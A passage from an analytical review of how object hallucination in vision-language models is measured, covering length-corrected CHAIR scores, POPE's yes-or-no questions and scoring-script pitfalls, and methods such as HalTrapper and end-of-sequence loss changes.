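They drew three non-overlapping sets of instructions at random from the 25 and scored each model on each set. They then calculated the relative standard deviation, which is the standard deviation of the three scores divided by their mean. It is zero when all three sets give the same score. They repeated the procedure ten times for each set size from three to eight instructions and averaged the results.

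With five instructions per set, the relative standard deviation of Qwen-VL's CHAIR_s on COCO was 0.34 under plain averaging and 0.05 under LeHaCE. With eight instructions, it was still 0.22 under plain averaging. LeHaCE was more stable than plain averaging for all 12 models on COCO with four or more instructions for CHAIR_s and five or more for CHAIR_i.

Three instructions were too few for LeHaCE to score LLaMA-Adapter-v2 consistently. The relative standard deviation of CHAIR_s was 0.80 under LeHaCE, compared with 0.32 under plain averaging. A line through three points is unreliable when the points have similar lengths, because small differences in score can make it slope steeply up or down. With a fourth instruction, the relative standard deviation under LeHaCE fell to 0.11.

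Wei and colleagues also used this test to justify fitting a straight line rather than a curve. For Qwen-VL's CHAIR_s with four instructions, the relative standard deviation was 0.15 for a straight line, 0.40 for a quadratic curve and 4.94 for a cubic one. With eight instructions, the figures were 0.04, 0.06 and 0.16.

That is a good reason to use a line when there are few instructions, but weak evidence that the true relationship is straight. A cubic curve has four adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through any four points of different lengths and will fit their noise as well. A line would therefore tend to win this test even if the true relationship were curved. Better evidence is the line's fit to all 25 points, which accounts for between 82% and 99% of the variation in CHAIR_s, depending on the model.

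A stable score means that two evaluators with different instructions would get similar numbers, but it can still reward a model for the wrong thing.

### What equal length leaves open

Wei and colleagues conclude that instructions affect hallucination only indirectly, by changing the length of the caption. Their experiment can't establish this, because they varied length by changing the instruction, so the two changed together. Tests that keep the prompt fixed and change the token budget separate the two effects better, although they also cut captions off.

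Some published measurements suggest that the instruction affects CHAIR_s apart from its effect on caption length. LLaMA-Adapter-v2 wrote 85 words on average when asked "Can you describe the scene in the image in great detail?" and 89 words when told to "Provide a detailed description of this image". CHAIR_s was 31% with the first prompt and 59% with the second. The fitted line predicts a difference of only about two points for four extra words.

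One instruction, "What objects or subjects are present in the image?", gave a higher CHAIR_s than the line predicts for 10 of the 12 models. The gap was largest for Otter, which scored 32.8% against a predicted 17.9%. This is probably because the question prompts a list, which names more objects in the same number of words. LeHaCE equalizes the number of words but not the number of object mentions.

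This also affects the comparison between models, because a model that describes the mood of the scene in the second half of a long caption would have a gentle slope even if it were no better at recognising objects. Wei and colleagues didn't measure coverage, which would help to show whether Gemini's low scores at 80 words came from making fewer mistakes or from mentioning fewer objects.

Some fitted values also lie outside the range of average lengths that a model produced. Lynx never averaged fewer than 35 words under any instruction, so its joint third place at 20 words is based on extrapolation. InternLM-XComposer never averaged more than 72, so its value at 80 words is also extrapolated, but over a shorter distance. InstructBLIP has points on both sides of 60 words but none between 44 and 76, because most instructions made it write either about 11 words or more than 75.

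Some pairs of models can't be compared at equal answer length because their answer lengths barely overlap. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (DatologyAI, 2026) compared the accuracy of vision-language models on 20 tests, using a regression to hold answer length constant. DatologyAI curates training data and was promoting its own concise models, so its conclusions need some caution, but it reported that one comparison failed. Its largest model wrote answers of around 30 tokens, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B averaged 1,284. Their answer-length distributions overlapped by only 2.2%, and DatologyAI concluded that it couldn't match the pair on length.

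The slope may not carry over from one experiment to another either. In the 2023 prompt experiments, LLaVA's captions grew by about 26 words and its CHAIR_s rose by 30 points, but the LeHaCE slope for LLaVA predicts a rise of about 8. The two groups used different prompts and images, and possibly different versions of the model, so each figure could be right for its own setup. But an evaluator can't use a slope from Wei and colleagues to correct someone else's scores.

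LeHaCE also needs several instructions, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. A published result with one prompt gives only one point, which isn't enough to fit a line. Most comparisons in papers on reducing hallucination use one prompt, so readers can't apply the method to them afterwards. An evaluator who wants to use LeHaCE has to generate captions under at least four or five instructions that produce clearly different lengths.

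### Longer captions and newer models

A straight line must fail at some length, because CHAIR_s can't exceed 100%. mPLUG-Owl2's line reaches 100% at 156 words and InstructBLIP's at 198. The newest Qwen models that Xie and colleagues tested wrote captions far longer than either length, but their CHAIR_s was only a little over 50%. The lines fitted in 2024 therefore can't be extended to the caption lengths that are now common.

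Caption length also doesn't reliably predict which of two different models will score worse. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) tested four conventional models and six diffusion models, which start with a fully masked answer and fill in its words over several steps. The models described 500 COCO images, with a limit of 128 tokens. Among the diffusion models, MMaDA wrote the shortest captions (64 words) and had the highest CHAIR_s, at 39.4%. LLaDA-V wrote 108 words and scored 30.7%.

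Atabuzzaman and Thomas take this as a sign that length doesn't explain their results. But it is also compatible with LeHaCE, whose fitted lines differ in height as well as slope. At 80 words, the 12 fitted scores range from 21.8% to 59%, and a gap that large can outweigh the effect of a 40-word difference in length.

Within one model, shorter captions again had a lower hallucination score. When Atabuzzaman and Thomas halved the number of steps that Dream-VL used to write a caption, its captions shrank from 76 words to 56 and CHAIR_s fell from 23.2% to 18.1%. The earlier calculation predicts 17.5% from the shortening alone. But the share of captions with language errors such as repetition or bad grammar, leaving aside captions that were cut off, rose from 1.2% to 43.8%. Atabuzzaman and Thomas attribute the better hallucination score to the shorter output. LaViDa-LLaDA's captions stayed at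 about 108 words after the same change, and its score worsened slightly, from 30.9% to 32.6%.

*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026), a medical benchmark, shows where the general rule fails for short answers. It tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, on 856 chest X-rays. Each model gave three answers per X-ray: a description of all visible findings, a yes-or-no answer about a particular finding with a brief explanation, and a differential diagnosis, which is a list of conditions that could explain the image. This produced 15,408 answers in total.

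Wang and Li found that longer answers were more likely to contain a hallucination, with a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.44. The correlations in LeHaCE are much higher, partly because Wei and colleagues averaged 256 captions into each point, while Wang and Li correlated individual answers. Averaging removes most of the variation between images and makes any trend look cleaner.

Wang and Li sorted the answers by length and divided them into fifths. The share with hallucinations fell from 59.1% in the shortest fifth (55 to 173 characters) to 34.6% in the second, then rose to 74.7% in the third, 92.9% in the fourth and 97.3% in the longest.

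Wang and Li attribute the high hallucination rate in the shortest fifth of answers to one model, BiomedCLIP. It compares the X-ray with a fixed list of findings and reports the ones that match well enough, rather than writing free text. Its answers are about 128 characters long for the two broader questions and 82 for the yes-or-no question. If nearly all of them were under 173 characters, they would make up about four fifths of the shortest group. BiomedCLIP's hallucination rate on the two broader questions was 79.1%.

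A list that short scores badly because *HalluCXR* fails an answer for missing a finding as well as for reporting one that isn't there. Omissions made up 58% of BiomedCLIP's errors. On normal X-rays, where there is nothing to omit, its hallucination rate was 7.6%, compared with 66% to 81% on X-rays with at least one finding. Brief answers like these would score much better under CHAIR's rules.

The hallucination rate in the second fifth is low mostly because of the type of question. This fifth covers answers of 173 to 413 characters, and the average yes-or-no answer from each of the other five models falls within that range. Four of those models had hallucination rates between 21% and 34% on yes-or-no questions. The longest answers came mainly from broader questions, especially the request for a differential diagnosis, which prompts a model to name conditions that may not be present. Some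 of the overall correlation between length and hallucination therefore comes from differences between questions.

Wang and Li checked this by looking at each question separately. They used AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen answer with a hallucination is longer than a randomly chosen answer without one. An AUC of 0.5 means that length does not help predict hallucination. The AUC was 0.782 over all answers, 0.789 for differential diagnoses, 0.645 for descriptions of findings and 0.449 for yes-or-no questions. The description task is the closest to captioning, and length predicted hallucination only moderately well there. On that task, GPT-5.1 averaged 2,084 characters per answer and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1,229, but GPT-5.1 had the lower hallucination rate, at 86.9% against 95.7%.

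## Why later parts of an answer contain more errors

Comparing captions at equal length makes sense if length shifts the score but reveals nothing about the model. It makes less sense if models write long captions partly because they keep describing after running out of objects they can recognise. In that case, the extra length is part of the fault, and matching captions by length removes some of what the comparison should measure. Knowing why errors become more common towards the end of an answer helps show which explanation is closer to the truth.

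### Where the errors are

Han, Cho and Hong (2026), in *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, split 1,500 of LLaVA-1.5's captions of COCO photographs into sentences. In first sentences, 4.1% of the objects mentioned were hallucinated, compared with 6.8% in the second, 9.7% in the third and 17.9% from the fourth onwards.

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, found the same pattern in three large vision-language models (LVLMs), LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL. They scored each object's position as its place in the answer divided by the answer's length. In each model, a randomly chosen hallucinated object had a later relative position than a randomly chosen real one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

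Position is still a crude guide to which objects are hallucinated. For LLaVA-1.5, flagging every object after a cut-off late enough to include only 5% of the real objects catches 4.3% of the hallucinated ones, which is no better than chance. The last objects in a caption are therefore not especially likely to be hallucinated. This may be because LLaVA-1.5 often ends with a general remark about the atmosphere of the scene, which repeats objects it has already named.

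*NoLan* (2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. Its token-level estimate of how likely LLaVA-1.5 is to hallucinate didn't vary consistently with position. But the published values cover only the first 13 tokens, roughly one sentence, so they provide little evidence about the later sentences where the other studies found most of the increase.

### Changing the context

A common explanation is that errors accumulate. A model predicts each word from the words before it, so uncertainty grows as the answer gets longer. Zheng and colleagues argue that the real cause is the model's growing reliance on context (the prompt, the image and the text written so far), which length only accompanies.

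They tested this by changing the context and checking where hallucinated objects appeared. In one experiment, they cropped 50 COCO images to a central square with about a third of the original area and re-annotated them by hand. In another, they added two sentences describing the image to the prompt and asked for other details. In both experiments, hallucinated objects appeared earlier in the answer.

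The longer prompt could have caused the second result, so Zheng and colleagues ran a version with the same number of sentences in each prompt. One prompt had no information about the image and was padded with remarks such as "It doesn't have to be important, just whatever comes to mind." The others replaced some of the padding with one or two sentences of real description. The more description the prompt contained, the earlier the hallucinated objects appeared.

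Both changes leave the model with fewer recognisable objects to mention. Cropping removes them from the picture, and the enriched prompt has already named them. The model therefore starts mentioning doubtful objects sooner. On this account, caption length matters because it roughly tracks how much of the recognisable content the model has already mentioned. However, the position score measures only where errors occur in an answer, not how many there are.

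Zheng and colleagues describe two pressures on the model, which they call completeness and coherence. Completeness means the answer should be thorough, so a model that has run out of recognised objects adds plausible ones. Coherence means the answer should stay consistent with what came before without repeating it. They suggest that this scatters the model's attention between the parts of the image already described and new ones.

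Evidence for scattered attention comes from comparing which parts of the image the model weighted when it named each object. Pairs of hallucinated objects in the same caption had more similar attention patterns than pairs of real objects. The model attended to a real object's location when naming it, but its attention tended to follow the same diffuse pattern for hallucinated objects.

Each model also answered five different prompts per image. On average, 30% of the hallucinated objects appeared in only one of the five answers, and the rest appeared in more than one. Random slips that accumulate with length should mostly differ between prompts, so this repetition suggests that the repeated hallucinations depend on what the model expects in that kind of scene.

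But the accumulation account is partly right, because one error can lead to another. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed hallucinated objects from the second sentence of captions and let the model continue. Later sentences then contained fewer hallucinated objects and more real ones. Removing hallucinated objects from the third sentence had a similar effect.

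The image's influence may also fade as the text grows. *Enhancing Visual Reliance in Text Generation* (2025) tracks words that recur in a caption, such as "cat", and measures how much the image changes the model's prediction each time. In its example, this effect shrinks as the caption gets longer.

### HalTrapper

If late errors come from context, it should be possible to remove them without shortening the answer. Zheng and colleagues built a method called HalTrapper to do this. It needs no retraining and works in three steps.

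1. **Induce.** HalTrapper lets the model finish a caption, then replaces the end marker with "There is also". The model has to name one more object after it has finished, and that object is often hallucinated. Separately, HalTrapper asks the model to imagine what might lie outside the frame in eight directions and to give a reason based on what is in the image.
2. **Detect.** It compares the attention pattern of the extra object with those of the objects in the caption, and treats close matches as suspects. It also adds objects that the model imagined outside the frame, unless they came up as often in the descriptions of what was inside it.
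3. **Suppress.** The model writes a new caption. At each step HalTrapper computes the score of every possible next word twice, once normally and once with the list of suspects placed after the image, then combines the two:

final score = (1 + α) × normal score − α × score with the suspects listed

Zheng and colleagues set α to 1. If listing the suspects raises the score of "chair" by 2, its final score is 2 below normal. Words that the list doesn't affect keep their normal scores.

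The attention comparison detects hallucinated objects better than position does. For LLaVA-1.5, the attention comparison gave a hallucinated object a higher score than a real one 82.3% of the time, compared with 70.7% for position. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of real objects, the attention comparison detected 43.3% of the hallucinated ones.

The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 on COCO images before and after applying HalTrapper, with three ways of choosing words. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next word, nucleus sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, and beam search keeps several candidate texts. F1 combines coverage with precision (the share of named objects that are actually in the image) and is high only when both are high.

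| Decoding | CHAIR_i | CHAIR_s | Coverage | F1 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 14.6 → 11.9 | 52.2 → 41.6 | 80.3 → 80.1 | 76.9 → 79.4 | 100.8 → 100.0 |
| Nucleus sampling | 18.8 → 14.5 | 58.6 → 48.6 | 76.4 → 77.7 | 72.0 → 76.1 | 105.2 → 100.9 |
| Beam search | 15.8 → 12.1 | 55.6 → 45.2 | 81.0 → 81.2 | 76.7 → 80.0 | 104.2 → 101.8 |

With greedy decoding, CHAIR_s fell by 10.6 points while length and coverage barely changed. By the earlier calculation, the change in length alone would lower CHAIR_s by about 0.3 points. CODE, a rival method, lowered CHAIR_s from 52.2% to 50.0%, but its captions were 12% shorter and coverage fell to 76.9%. Shortening alone would be expected to lower CHAIR_s further, to about 47.6%, so CODE's result is not evidence of a real gain on that measure.

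A method can also keep captions long by repeating details. Zheng and colleagues noticed this with PAI, which increases the model's attention to the image. In one example, PAI's caption of a harbour described the same two boats several times. When GPT-4o rated captions of 50 images for detail on a scale of 1 to 10, PAI averaged 5.47, plain LLaVA-1.5 6.18 and HalTrapper 6.38.

HalTrapper helped newer models less. On AMBER, it lowered the share of answers containing a hallucination from 47.9% to 36.3% for LLaVA-1.5, but only from 50.3% to 46.1% for Qwen2-VL and from 37.5% to 32.7% for Janus Pro. Coverage changed by about one point for each model.

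These results show that a caption of about 100 words can contain fewer errors than LLaVA-1.5 normally makes at that length. Training can have a similar effect. In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025), a retrained version of LLaVA-NeXT hallucinated less at 80% of the maximum length than the original did at 40%. Length alone therefore doesn't determine the error rate. Zheng and colleagues also take HalTrapper's success as confirmation of their explanation, but that is weaker evidence, because suppressing likely errors would help regardless of what caused them.

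### Training a model to stop

HalTrapper changes the content of the caption but not its length. An earlier approach made the model stop sooner. *Less is More* (Yue, Zhang and Jin, 2024) traced part of the hallucination problem to the end-of-sequence token, a special token that ends the answer when the model generates it. The model assigns this token a probability at every step, as it does for ordinary words, but in practice the token becomes likely only at the end of a sentence.

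Yue and colleagues argue that overly detailed training captions disrupt this choice. Developers often produce these captions by having a language model merge notes from several annotators or specialised vision models into a long paragraph. The paragraph can mention small or easily confused objects that the model in training can't make out, but the model learns to name them anyway. It also learns to continue, because each time a training caption goes on after a full stop, training lowers the probability of ending there.

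They then tested whether LLaVA-1.5 still had some ability to detect when a description was complete. The probability of the end token normally rises as a caption gets longer. It rose further when they added noise to the image, and fell when they placed an unrelated second image beside the first or hid the first 30 tokens of the text. If the model had learned only a typical caption length, changing the image would not have affected this probability.

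Their remedy changes one detail of the training loss. Ordinary training minimises the following at each position, where y is the correct next token and z_j is the model's raw score for token j:

−log [ exp(z_y) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j) ]

The sum covers the whole vocabulary, including the end token, so making the correct word more likely also makes stopping less likely. Yue and colleagues leave the end token out of the sum wherever the training caption continues, which means training no longer penalises the model for assigning probability to stopping there. They keep the ordinary loss where the caption ends, so the model still learns to stop at that point.

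The new loss discourages a model from continuing too long but not from stopping too soon, so whether it stops at a sensible point depends on its existing ability to judge when an answer is complete.

The table shows four models before and after one round of further training on 23,000 detailed captions. The expected CHAIR_s comes from the same calculation as before.

| Model | Average length | CHAIR_i | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_s expected from length alone | Coverage |
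|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 100.6 → 79.7 | 15.4 → 12.3 | 50.0 → 40.2 | 42.3 | 77.1 → 75.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 100.9 → 85.1 | 13.0 → 11.4 | 47.2 → 36.8 | 41.6 | 77.3 → 75.3 |
| LLaVA-7B | 57.8 → 39.9 | 13.8 → 13.2 | 35.4 → 27.0 | 26.0 | 64.8 → 57.1 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 87.2 → 62.2 | 11.1 → 9.8 | 38.0 → 27.0 | 28.9 | 66.3 → 66.6 |

Further training with the ordinary loss left LLaVA-1.5's hallucination scores near their original level, so the improvement came from the change to the loss. But the four models didn't benefit equally. MiniGPT-v2's captions became 29% shorter without losing any coverage, which suggests that it dropped mostly padding and errors. LLaVA-7B's captions shrank by about as much, but coverage fell by nearly eight points and CHAIR_i hardly changed. Shorter captions alone would produce about the same improvement in CHAIR_s as LLaVA-7B showed.

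Yue and colleagues also tried removing harmful captions from the training data. They scored each training example with an already trained model, where p is the probability that this model gives to the end token at each position:

S_neg = −Σ log(1 − p), over positions where the example continues

S_pos = −Σ log p, over positions where the example ends

S_neg is high when a training example continues where the scoring model would have stopped. S_pos is high when an example ends where the scoring model would have continued, so training on that example can teach a model to stop. Yue and colleagues removed the 20% of examples with the highest S_neg − S_pos and trained LLaVA-7B on the rest.

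The model's captions shrank from 57.8 to 45.5 words and CHAIR_s fell from 35.4% to 27.0%, but coverage also dropped, from 64.8% to 58.9%. Removing the 20% of training examples with the lowest scores instead produced captions of 100.6 words and a CHAIR_s of 46.6%. The training examples had nearly the same average length in both cases (168 and 177), so the model's caption length depended heavily on which examples it learned to stop from, not just on their length.

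### Selective and uniform stopping

A shorter caption may score better because the model stopped when it had nothing more to report with confidence. In that case, the model has a useful ability and deserves the better score. Yue and colleagues' experiments with altered images support this interpretation, since they show that the image's content affects when LLaVA-1.5 stops. A length-matched comparison would hide this ability because it ignores where each model would have stopped on its own.

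Alternatively, the model may have learned to write less about every image. That would also improve both versions of CHAIR, even if the model's stopping point did not depend on whether it had run out of evidence.

Accuracy on yes-or-no questions can't show why later parts of an answer contain more errors. LLaVA-1.5 scored 86.9% on POPE before Yue and colleagues' training and 86.8% after it. The training evidently didn't help the model recognise objects, but a model can get better at stopping without getting better at recognition.

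The two interpretations differ on whether the omitted objects would have been wrong more often than those the model kept. Yue and colleagues found 337 objects that the original LLaVA-1.5 had named and the retrained version had not, of which 244 (72.4%) were hallucinated. They also report that the original captions named an average of 2.45 real and 0.90 hallucinated objects. If both sets of figures come from the same 500 captions, only about 15% of the objects that the retrained model kept were hallucinated.

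That is a large gap, but stopping after the same number of mentions regardless of the image would also produce a gap. In the constructed example of rising error rates, a model that always stops after two mentions keeps objects that are wrong 3.5% of the time and omits objects that are wrong 20% of the time. The test therefore needs a baseline, namely the objects that a uniform cut to the same length would have removed.

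Yue and colleagues included two such baselines. One kept a fixed percentage of the words in every caption, and the other raised the probability of the end token as the caption grew. Both reduced hallucination, but either by less than the new training did or with a greater loss of coverage. This is the best evidence that LLaVA-1.5's stopping was selective, although it comes from single training runs on one model. LLaVA-7B lost so much coverage that it may not have outperformed these baselines.

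Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Visual Gap*, made a similar comparison with training captions. They asked a model several times about each detail in a caption and removed the details it got wrong more often than a set threshold. Models trained on these captions balanced accuracy and coverage better than models trained on captions with whole sentences deleted, but they still lost much of their coverage. With the threshold at 20%, human raters judged 82.9% of LLaVA-7B's statements correct, up from 66.6%, but its captions conveyed only 31.8% of the reference description, down from 48.1%. The captions also shrank from 109 words to 55.

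Some newer methods make stopping depend directly on the image. The method in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection* (2025), for example, ends an answer when the image's influence on the next token falls below a threshold. Han and colleagues apply a similar rule to whole sentences. For each sentence after the first, they measure how much more probable it is given the real image than given a blank input. They cut the caption at the first sentence where this increase falls below a threshold.

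For LLaVA-1.5, this lowered CHAIR_s from 21.9% to 10.9% and CHAIR_i from 7.1% to 5.8%. It also shortened the average caption from 3.3 sentences to 1.5. Han and colleagues don't report coverage or compare the result with a uniform cut. They report that their captions became more similar to COCO's human captions, but the human captions are single sentences, so shortening alone could explain the increased similarity.

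The published error rates for each sentence position allow a rough version of the missing comparison with random cutting. Suppose an evaluator kept only the first sentence of a randomly chosen 54% of the captions and the first two sentences of the rest. The captions would average 1.5 sentences, the same as with cutting guided by the image. CHAIR_i would be about 5.0% if first and second sentences name equally many objects, and CHAIR_s would be at most 11.5%. Random cutting would therefore do roughly as well as cutting guided by the image.

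## Whether yes-or-no questions escape the effect

A CHAIR score depends partly on when a model stops describing the image. POPE asks only yes-or-no questions about particular objects, such as "Is there a dog in the image?", so a model can't leave an object out by ending its answer early.

### Six questions about each photograph

Li and colleagues built POPE from 500 COCO photographs, each with more than three annotated objects. They ask six questions about each photograph, three about objects that are in it and three about objects that are not. The test has three versions, which differ only in how they choose the absent objects:

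- The random version picks any absent objects.
- The popular version picks the absent objects that are most common in the whole dataset.
- The adversarial version picks absent objects that often appear together with the ones in the image, such as a refrigerator for a photograph of a kitchen.

Each version has 3,000 questions, and the correct answer to half of them is "yes". The scores are:

accuracy = correct answers ÷ all answers

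precision = correct "yes" answers ÷ all "yes" answers

recall = correct "yes" answers ÷ all questions about present objects

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Li and colleagues use F1 as the main score and also report how often a model answers "yes". The adversarial version is usually the hardest. InstructBLIP's F1, for example, was 89.3% on the random version, 83.5% on the popular one and 78.5% on the adversarial one.

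The case for POPE is that its expected answers are single words. An evaluator doesn't have to extract objects from a caption, so neither the caption's length nor the wording of the instruction should affect the result. Yue and colleagues' training shortened LLaVA-1.5's captions but left its accuracy on POPE almost unchanged, which supports the claim about length.

Li and colleagues also checked whether models' captions agree with their answers. InstructBLIP answered "no" when asked about 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 and mentioned five. This is some evidence of consistency, but a model with short captions could easily get a similar result because it mentions few objects. InstructBLIP's captions mentioned only 664 objects, or about 1.3 per photograph if the check covered all 500.

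### A stability test with little room to move

To show that POPE is less sensitive to prompts than CHAIR, Li and colleagues tested LLaVA with four wordings of the POPE question, such as "Can you see a dog in the image?", and the four caption requests from their CHAIR test. POPE's F1 score averaged 67.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.78 points, while CHAIR_i averaged 13.9%, with a standard deviation of 3.22 points.

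The comparison is less informative than it looks because LLaVA answered "yes" to almost every question. It did so 95% of the time on the random version, 97% on the popular one and 99% on the adversarial one. A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 66.7% even if it cannot recognise objects. LLaVA's four F1 scores were 68.65%, 66.83%, 66.67% and 67.58%. On average they were 0.76 points above the score for always answering "yes", a margin about as large as the standard deviation. Rewording the question could hardly change LLaVA's F1 as long as it kept answering "yes".

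The two sets of prompts weren't equivalent either, because the four POPE questions were paraphrases, while the caption requests led LLaVA to write captions of different lengths. MiniGPT-4 or InstructBLIP would have made a better test because they answered "no" much more often, but Li and colleagues report the four-prompt comparison only for LLaVA.

Results from another group suggest that POPE scores can vary much more between set-ups. *HallE-Control* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a retitled version of the CCEval paper, also reports POPE results for LLaVA. The model answered "yes" to between 64% and 77% of the questions, and its F1 on the random version of POPE was 81.3%, compared with 68.7% in Li and colleagues' test. Both groups used a 13-billion-parameter language model, but the versions of LLaVA or the prompts may have differed, so the gap does not isolate the effect of either.

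### How a script scores the answer

Models are supposed to answer POPE questions with "yes" or "no", but they often reply in sentences. A widely copied scoring script keeps only the text before the first full stop, removes commas and splits what remains at the spaces. It counts the answer as "no" if any of the resulting words is "No", "no" or "not", and as "yes" otherwise, even if the answer is blank.

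Three constructed answers to "Is there a dog in the image?" show how this can fail.

| Constructed answer | Meaning | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| "The image shows a kitchen. There is no dog." | No | Yes |
| "There isn't a dog." | No | Yes |
| "There is a dog, but it is not on the sofa." | Yes | No |

The first answer fails because the script discards the second sentence, which contains the actual reply. The second fails because "isn't" is not on the list of negative words. In the third, "not" refers to the dog's position, but the script counts it as a denial that there is a dog.

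These mistakes can lower or raise a model's score. If the kitchen has no dog, the first answer is correct but counts as a hallucination. If there is a dog, the same answer is wrong but counts as correct. The third answer would also count as correct if the model had imagined the dog.

The effect on F1 also depends on the model. A hypothetical model that answers 90% of the questions correctly, whether the object is present or absent, has an F1 of 90%. If the script misread a fifth of its "no" answers as "yes", its F1 would fall to 83.6%. For a very cautious model that recognises only 40% of the present objects and never says "yes" to an absent one, the same mistake would raise F1 from 57.1% to 60.5%.

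Longer answers give the script more chances to misclassify them, since the part that answers the question may come after the first full stop, or "not" may refer to something else. Li and colleagues acknowledge that models sometimes answer without an explicit "yes" or "no", and that matching words can then give inaccurate results.

Evaluators can ignore the generated text and compare the scores that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its first token. The choice of tokens can cause problems, however, as Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) found with LLaVA-1.5 in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*. The model's vocabulary has separate tokens for "yes" and "Yes", and for each of these with a space in front. One rule compares only the lower-case "yes" and "no" tokens without a space. In 9,000 POPE questions, LLaVA-1.5 never produced either token and always began its answer with "Yes" or "No" preceded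 by a space.

On the adversarial version, LLaVA-1.5 answered "No" 1,644 times, and the faulty rule counted 924 of those answers as "yes". F1 was 76.1% under this rule and 82.2% when Jayakumar and Thilak included the tokens the model used. The answers were identical, so the entire 6.1-point difference came from how the evaluator classified them.

Jayakumar and Thilak looked at six papers on reducing hallucination in LLaVA-1.5, and five of them reported gains on the adversarial version that were smaller than this difference. The papers' starting scores for the same model ranged from 73.5% to 82.1%. None of the papers states its rule for reading answers, so it isn't clear whether any of them used the faulty one. The starting scores could also differ because of the prompt or the numerical precision at which the model ran.

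In the same audit, text parsing failed for InstructBLIP. The text that Jayakumar and Thilak's program recovered didn't begin with the model's answer, so the program looked for the first "yes" or "no" in the wrong place. InstructBLIP's F1 came out at 66.7% on all three versions, as if it had always said "yes". When they used the token scores instead, F1 was between 81.8% and 88.2%.

### OPOPE

One variant of POPE, introduced in *HALC* (2024), uses captions instead of yes-or-no answers. Chen, Zhao and colleagues wanted to compare their method, which changes how a model picks each word, with methods that rewrite a finished caption. Those methods have no caption to rewrite when a model answers a yes-or-no question. They also worried that models with small language components answer questions unreliably.

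Offline POPE (OPOPE) keeps POPE's lists of present and absent objects but asks the model only for a detailed description. Each listed object counts as a "yes" if the description mentions it and a "no" if it doesn't. A model can therefore avoid false "yes" answers by writing less, just as it can under CHAIR.

Omissions now count as wrong answers, which should discourage short captions. But Chen and colleagues deliberately reduce their weight by replacing F1 with:

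F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall), with β = 0.2

With β = 1 this is the ordinary F1, and smaller values give recall less influence. They trust recall less here than in the original test because whether a description includes the particular objects on POPE's list is partly a matter of chance. A missing object may only mean that the model described something else.

That is a fair point about captions, but weighting precision so heavily brings back much of the length problem. A hypothetical model that names only 25% of the listed present objects with 98% precision has an F_β of 88.1%, and one that names 60% with 90% precision has an F_β of 88.3%. These scores are nearly equal, although the models' ordinary F1 scores would be 39.8% and 72%.

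The published results show the effect of the same weighting. With MiniGPT-4, HALC had the highest F_β, at 86.92%, and LURE, a rewriting method, had 86.76%. LURE had the higher accuracy (68.1% against 66.8%). Chen and colleagues don't list recall in their main results, but the formula implies about 37% for HALC and 40% for LURE. HALC still had the higher F_β because its precision was one point higher. The F_β gap is far too small to separate the two methods, since the reported standard deviations are above 11 points.

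### Where POPE disagrees with captions

A yes-or-no question tests whether a model can tell if an object named in the question is in the image. When writing a caption, the model also has to choose which objects to name, and a model can be good at the first task without being good at the second. Zhai and colleagues ran the same four models on POPE and on CCEval, their test of detailed captions.

| Model | POPE adversarial, F1 | POPE adversarial, "yes" share | CCEval CHAIR_s | CCEval CHAIR_i | CCEval caption length (words) |
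|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shikra-7B | 82.3 | 46.6 | 83 | 24.4 | 109 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 77.3 | 73.0 | 72 | 22.3 | 108 |
| LLaVA-13B | 71.6 | 77.1 | 79 | 23.8 | 108 |
| LLaVA-7B | 68.6 | 86.9 | 72 | 19.7 | 92 |

Shikra was clearly the best on the adversarial version of POPE but had the worst hallucination scores on captions. LLaVA-7B was last on POPE but had the lowest CHAIR_i. Its captions were shorter than Shikra's but named about as many objects (9.2 against 9.1), so naming fewer objects doesn't explain its lower CHAIR_i.

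Shikra scores nearly 11 points higher than LLaVA-13B on POPE, but its CHAIR_s is worse by four captions out of 100. So small a gap is weak evidence that Shikra hallucinates more in captions, though it is better evidence that Shikra's lead on POPE doesn't carry over to captions. Zhai and colleagues concluded that yes-or-no tests don't consistently capture hallucination in detailed captions.

POPE also inherits mistakes from COCO's annotations. For *RePOPE* (2025), Neuhaus and Hein had two people re-label the objects in all 500 images. Of the questions originally labelled "yes", 9.3% were mislabelled and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of those labelled "no". For example, COCO's annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop, and had missed people in the background. The ambiguous cases included whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

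Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models again. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth by average F1, while the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The smaller model had answered "yes" to 54% of the original questions and the larger one to 44%. Under the old labels, a model lost a point for correctly answering that there was no laptop beside the mouse and keyboard. The errors therefore helped the scores of models that often answer "yes", whereas CHAIR gives better scores to models that name few objects.

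The original F1 scores of the 17 models all lay between 85.7% and 90.1%, so small changes could reorder them. Even after the corrections, many models also answered more than 90% of each kind of question correctly, which leaves POPE little room to distinguish between them.

### Reasoning before the answer

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a one-word answer may follow a long chain of reasoning. Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, ran POPE with the added instruction "Please answer this question in one word." This instruction makes the final answer easy to score, but the model still reasons first.

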